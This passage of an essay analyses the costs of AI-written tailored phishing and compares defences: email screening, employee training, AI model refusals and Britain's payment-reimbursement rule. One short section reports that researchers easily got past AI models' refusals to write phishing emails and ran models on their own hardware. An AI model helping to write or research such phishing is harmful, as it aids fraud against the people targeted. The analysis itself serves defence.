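Screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus, at 2025 prices. Heiding and colleagues calculate that, at their lowest conversion rate, screening pays for itself if phishing makes up at least 0.69% to 2.56% of all email, depending on the model. They put the actual share at about 1%. But their thresholds are correct only if recipients click on every phishing email.

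With the Braunschweig click rate and the middle conversion rate, if each victim lost $136, ten tailored phishing emails would cost their recipients about $3 in total, roughly the price of the cheapest screening. If each victim lost $1,120, the total would be $26, and screening would be well worth it. False alarms may cost more than the model does. If 1% of genuine emails set one off and each alarm takes a minute to sort out, false alarms add almost $6 per 1,000 emails at the average American wage.

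A filter that stopped 97% of emails would raise the offender's cost per victim from $17 to about $620. The test-case scam would lose money once filters stopped 87% of the emails, or 98.5% if it took $1,120 from each victim. A very good filter is the strongest defence before the click, but the one in Braunschweig stopped hardly any of these emails.

### Training

The best evidence on training comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes an eight-month randomized experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

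On average across the experiment's ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The difference, 1.7 percentage points before rounding, is real but small. After allowing for which emails people received and how often they had failed before, the researchers found that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5% (plausible range 5% to 14%). Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had completed it long ago.

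The choice of story affected clicks far more than training did. An email about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%, so an offender can more than offset training by choosing a better story. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, so those who avoid the first few emails may still click on a later one.

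The result was weak partly because people hardly looked at the training. They closed 37% to 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the type, and completed only 24% of the sessions. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among those given a static page, each extra session completed was associated with an 18.5% increase in the odds of clicking again.

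*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that voluntary training after a click did not improve later detection. Of the people with training, 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 without it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covered 19,341 university employees over 17 test campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else.

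Hydari and colleagues estimated that between 1.4 and 7.1 points of that gap came from the earlier click and the lesson that followed it, and the rest from lasting differences between people. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. The researchers suspect that clicking without consequences can make people bolder. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

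Reporting may be the more useful habit to teach. Employees in that study reported 5.6% of the test emails. At that rate, a mailing to 4,000 people would produce more than 200 reports, and a security team could delete the remaining copies before many people had opened them.

If training cuts clicks by an eighth, the cost per victim in the test case rises from $17 to about $19.50. None of these three studies tested emails tailored to individuals. Czybik and colleagues recommend adding such emails to training, but it is unknown whether that would work better.

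### Refusals by AI models

AI models' refusals have proved unreliable. Heiding and colleagues got past them easily when writing emails and met none when researching people. Even perfect refusals by hosted models would not have stopped the Braunschweig emails, because the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, as an offender can.

Refusals can keep offenders from using the best models. If a stronger model could match the 24% click rate of the researcher who wrote by hand, keeping offenders on weaker ones would prevent more than half of those clicks. That benefit would last only until downloadable models performed as well. Companies can also close the accounts of users who process strangers' profiles in bulk. This adds to offenders' costs but, like refusals, affects only those who use a hosted service.

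### Stopping the payment

Banks get a last chance to stop a scam when the victim sends the money. In Britain, this kind of scam is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim authorises the transfer. British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims since October 2024. An earlier reimbursement code was voluntary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Firms must now usually pay within five days, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, according to Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust*.

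The refund rule works through the banks, since the offender keeps the money. A sending bank that lets a suspicious payment through now shares the loss, so it has a reason to stop more of them, which lowers *q*. The receiving bank also pays half, so it has a reason to find and close mule accounts, which raises *h*.

The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated the policy's first year for the Payment Systems Regulator, with results published in July 2026. Losses to APP scams over Faster Payments, the British system for instant bank transfers, fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that there were also about 35,000 fewer cases and that the firms with the worst records improved most. We would expect this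 if the rule worked by changing the banks' incentives.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found no evidence that compulsory refunds had made customers significantly more careless, a concern critics have raised. It did find that payment firms' costs had risen and that some payments had become less convenient.

Newer industry data are less encouraging. Losses to APP fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The two sets of figures measure different things. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* explains that the evaluation dated each scam by the payment, while the industry data use the date the firm closed the claim. The industry data also include international and business payments,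 which the rule doesn't cover.

Some of the 2026 increase may therefore come from older scams or from payments the rule doesn't cover. But refunds under the rule reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), so some of the increase probably falls under the rule. The 21% is a reasonable estimate for the first year, and offenders may have adapted since.

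### Why stopping payments can matter more than stopping clicks

In the formula *c/(p·q) + h/q*, the click rate *p* affects only the first term, and the conversion rate *q* affects both. A defence that prevents clicks reduces the number of victims but also saves the offender the follow-up work. A defence that blocks the payment takes effect after the offender has spent days on the conversation.

The table applies the measured effects to the test case with $2 of follow-up per click. For the payment rule, it attributes the whole 21% fall in losses to a lower *q*. This is a rough assumption because offenders may also have tried less often or taken smaller sums.

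| Defence | Cost per victim | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|
| None | $102 | $0.08 |
| Training cuts clicks by an eighth | $105 | $0.06 |
| A filter stops half the emails | $119 | $0.02 |
| Payment rule cuts payments by 21% | $129 | $0.01 |
| A filter stops 97% of the emails | $706 | −$0.04 |

The payment rule reduces the offender's profit more than a filter that stops half the emails does. Defenders could eliminate the profit by cutting either clicks by two thirds or payments per click by only a quarter. Payment checks also work however the scammer reached the victim, while an email filter doesn't stop phone calls or messages on a networking site.

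Cutting clicks or payments by the same percentage reduces the number of victims, *N·p·q*, equally. Payments need a smaller cut than clicks to make the scam unprofitable, but the size of that advantage depends on follow-up being expensive. If an automated call costing 39 cents replaces the $2 of human work, wiping out the profit takes an 86% cut in clicks or a 75% cut in payments. Cheap AI conversations would therefore erode much of the advantage of stopping payments.

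Larger payoffs weaken both kinds of defence. At $1,120 per victim and $2 per click, clicks would have to fall by 98% or payments by 91% to make the scam unprofitable. Neither training nor the British rule comes close to either reduction, so against high-value fraud they reduce the number of victims but don't drive offenders out of business.

### Delays, name checks and second channels

Britain has two other measures aimed at the payment. Confirmation of payee compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. Legislation on delayed payments gives banks more time to investigate suspicious transfers. Frontier Economics listed both as outside the scope of its evaluation, so the 21% is not an estimate of either measure's effect.

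The name check should help most when a scammer poses as a company but collects through a mule's personal account. The scammer can try to explain away the mismatch or find a mule whose account has a suitable name, but needing a suitable name makes recruitment harder and so raises *h*. Delaying payments gives banks more time to stop fraud. If money leaves a mule's account within 15 minutes, a bank that notices the fraud an hour later is too late, but a bank that holds the payment overnight may still stop it. Delays also make some genuine payments arrive late.

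The US House Financial Services Committee advanced bills on June 30, 2026 to give banks more flexibility in fighting payments fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). The largest American losses occur when victims buy cryptocurrency and send it to the scammer, and bank rules do little once that has happened. Banks have their best chance to stop these losses earlier, when the victim transfers money to buy the cryptocurrency.

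Organizations can also limit what an offender gains from a click. Czybik and colleagues consider technical controls the most reliable protection, including a second login step, so that a stolen password isn't enough, and accounts that can reach only what their owners need. These controls lower *q* when the offender wants access to a system, but they don't help when the victim is willing to pay.

For payments, the equivalent is to check the request through a second channel, such as calling a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details. The models in the Heiding detection test often gave this advice too. The person paying has to make the call, because an incoming call may come from the scammer, perhaps in a cloned voice. I have found no trial that measures how much fraud such checks prevent, but they take only a few minutes and should work equally well against a human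 scammer and a language model.

If Dana's recruiter had claimed to work for a real company, a call to its main number would probably have ended the scam before she paid. If the company was invented, she would have had nobody independent to call, and the name check on her payment might have been her only warning.
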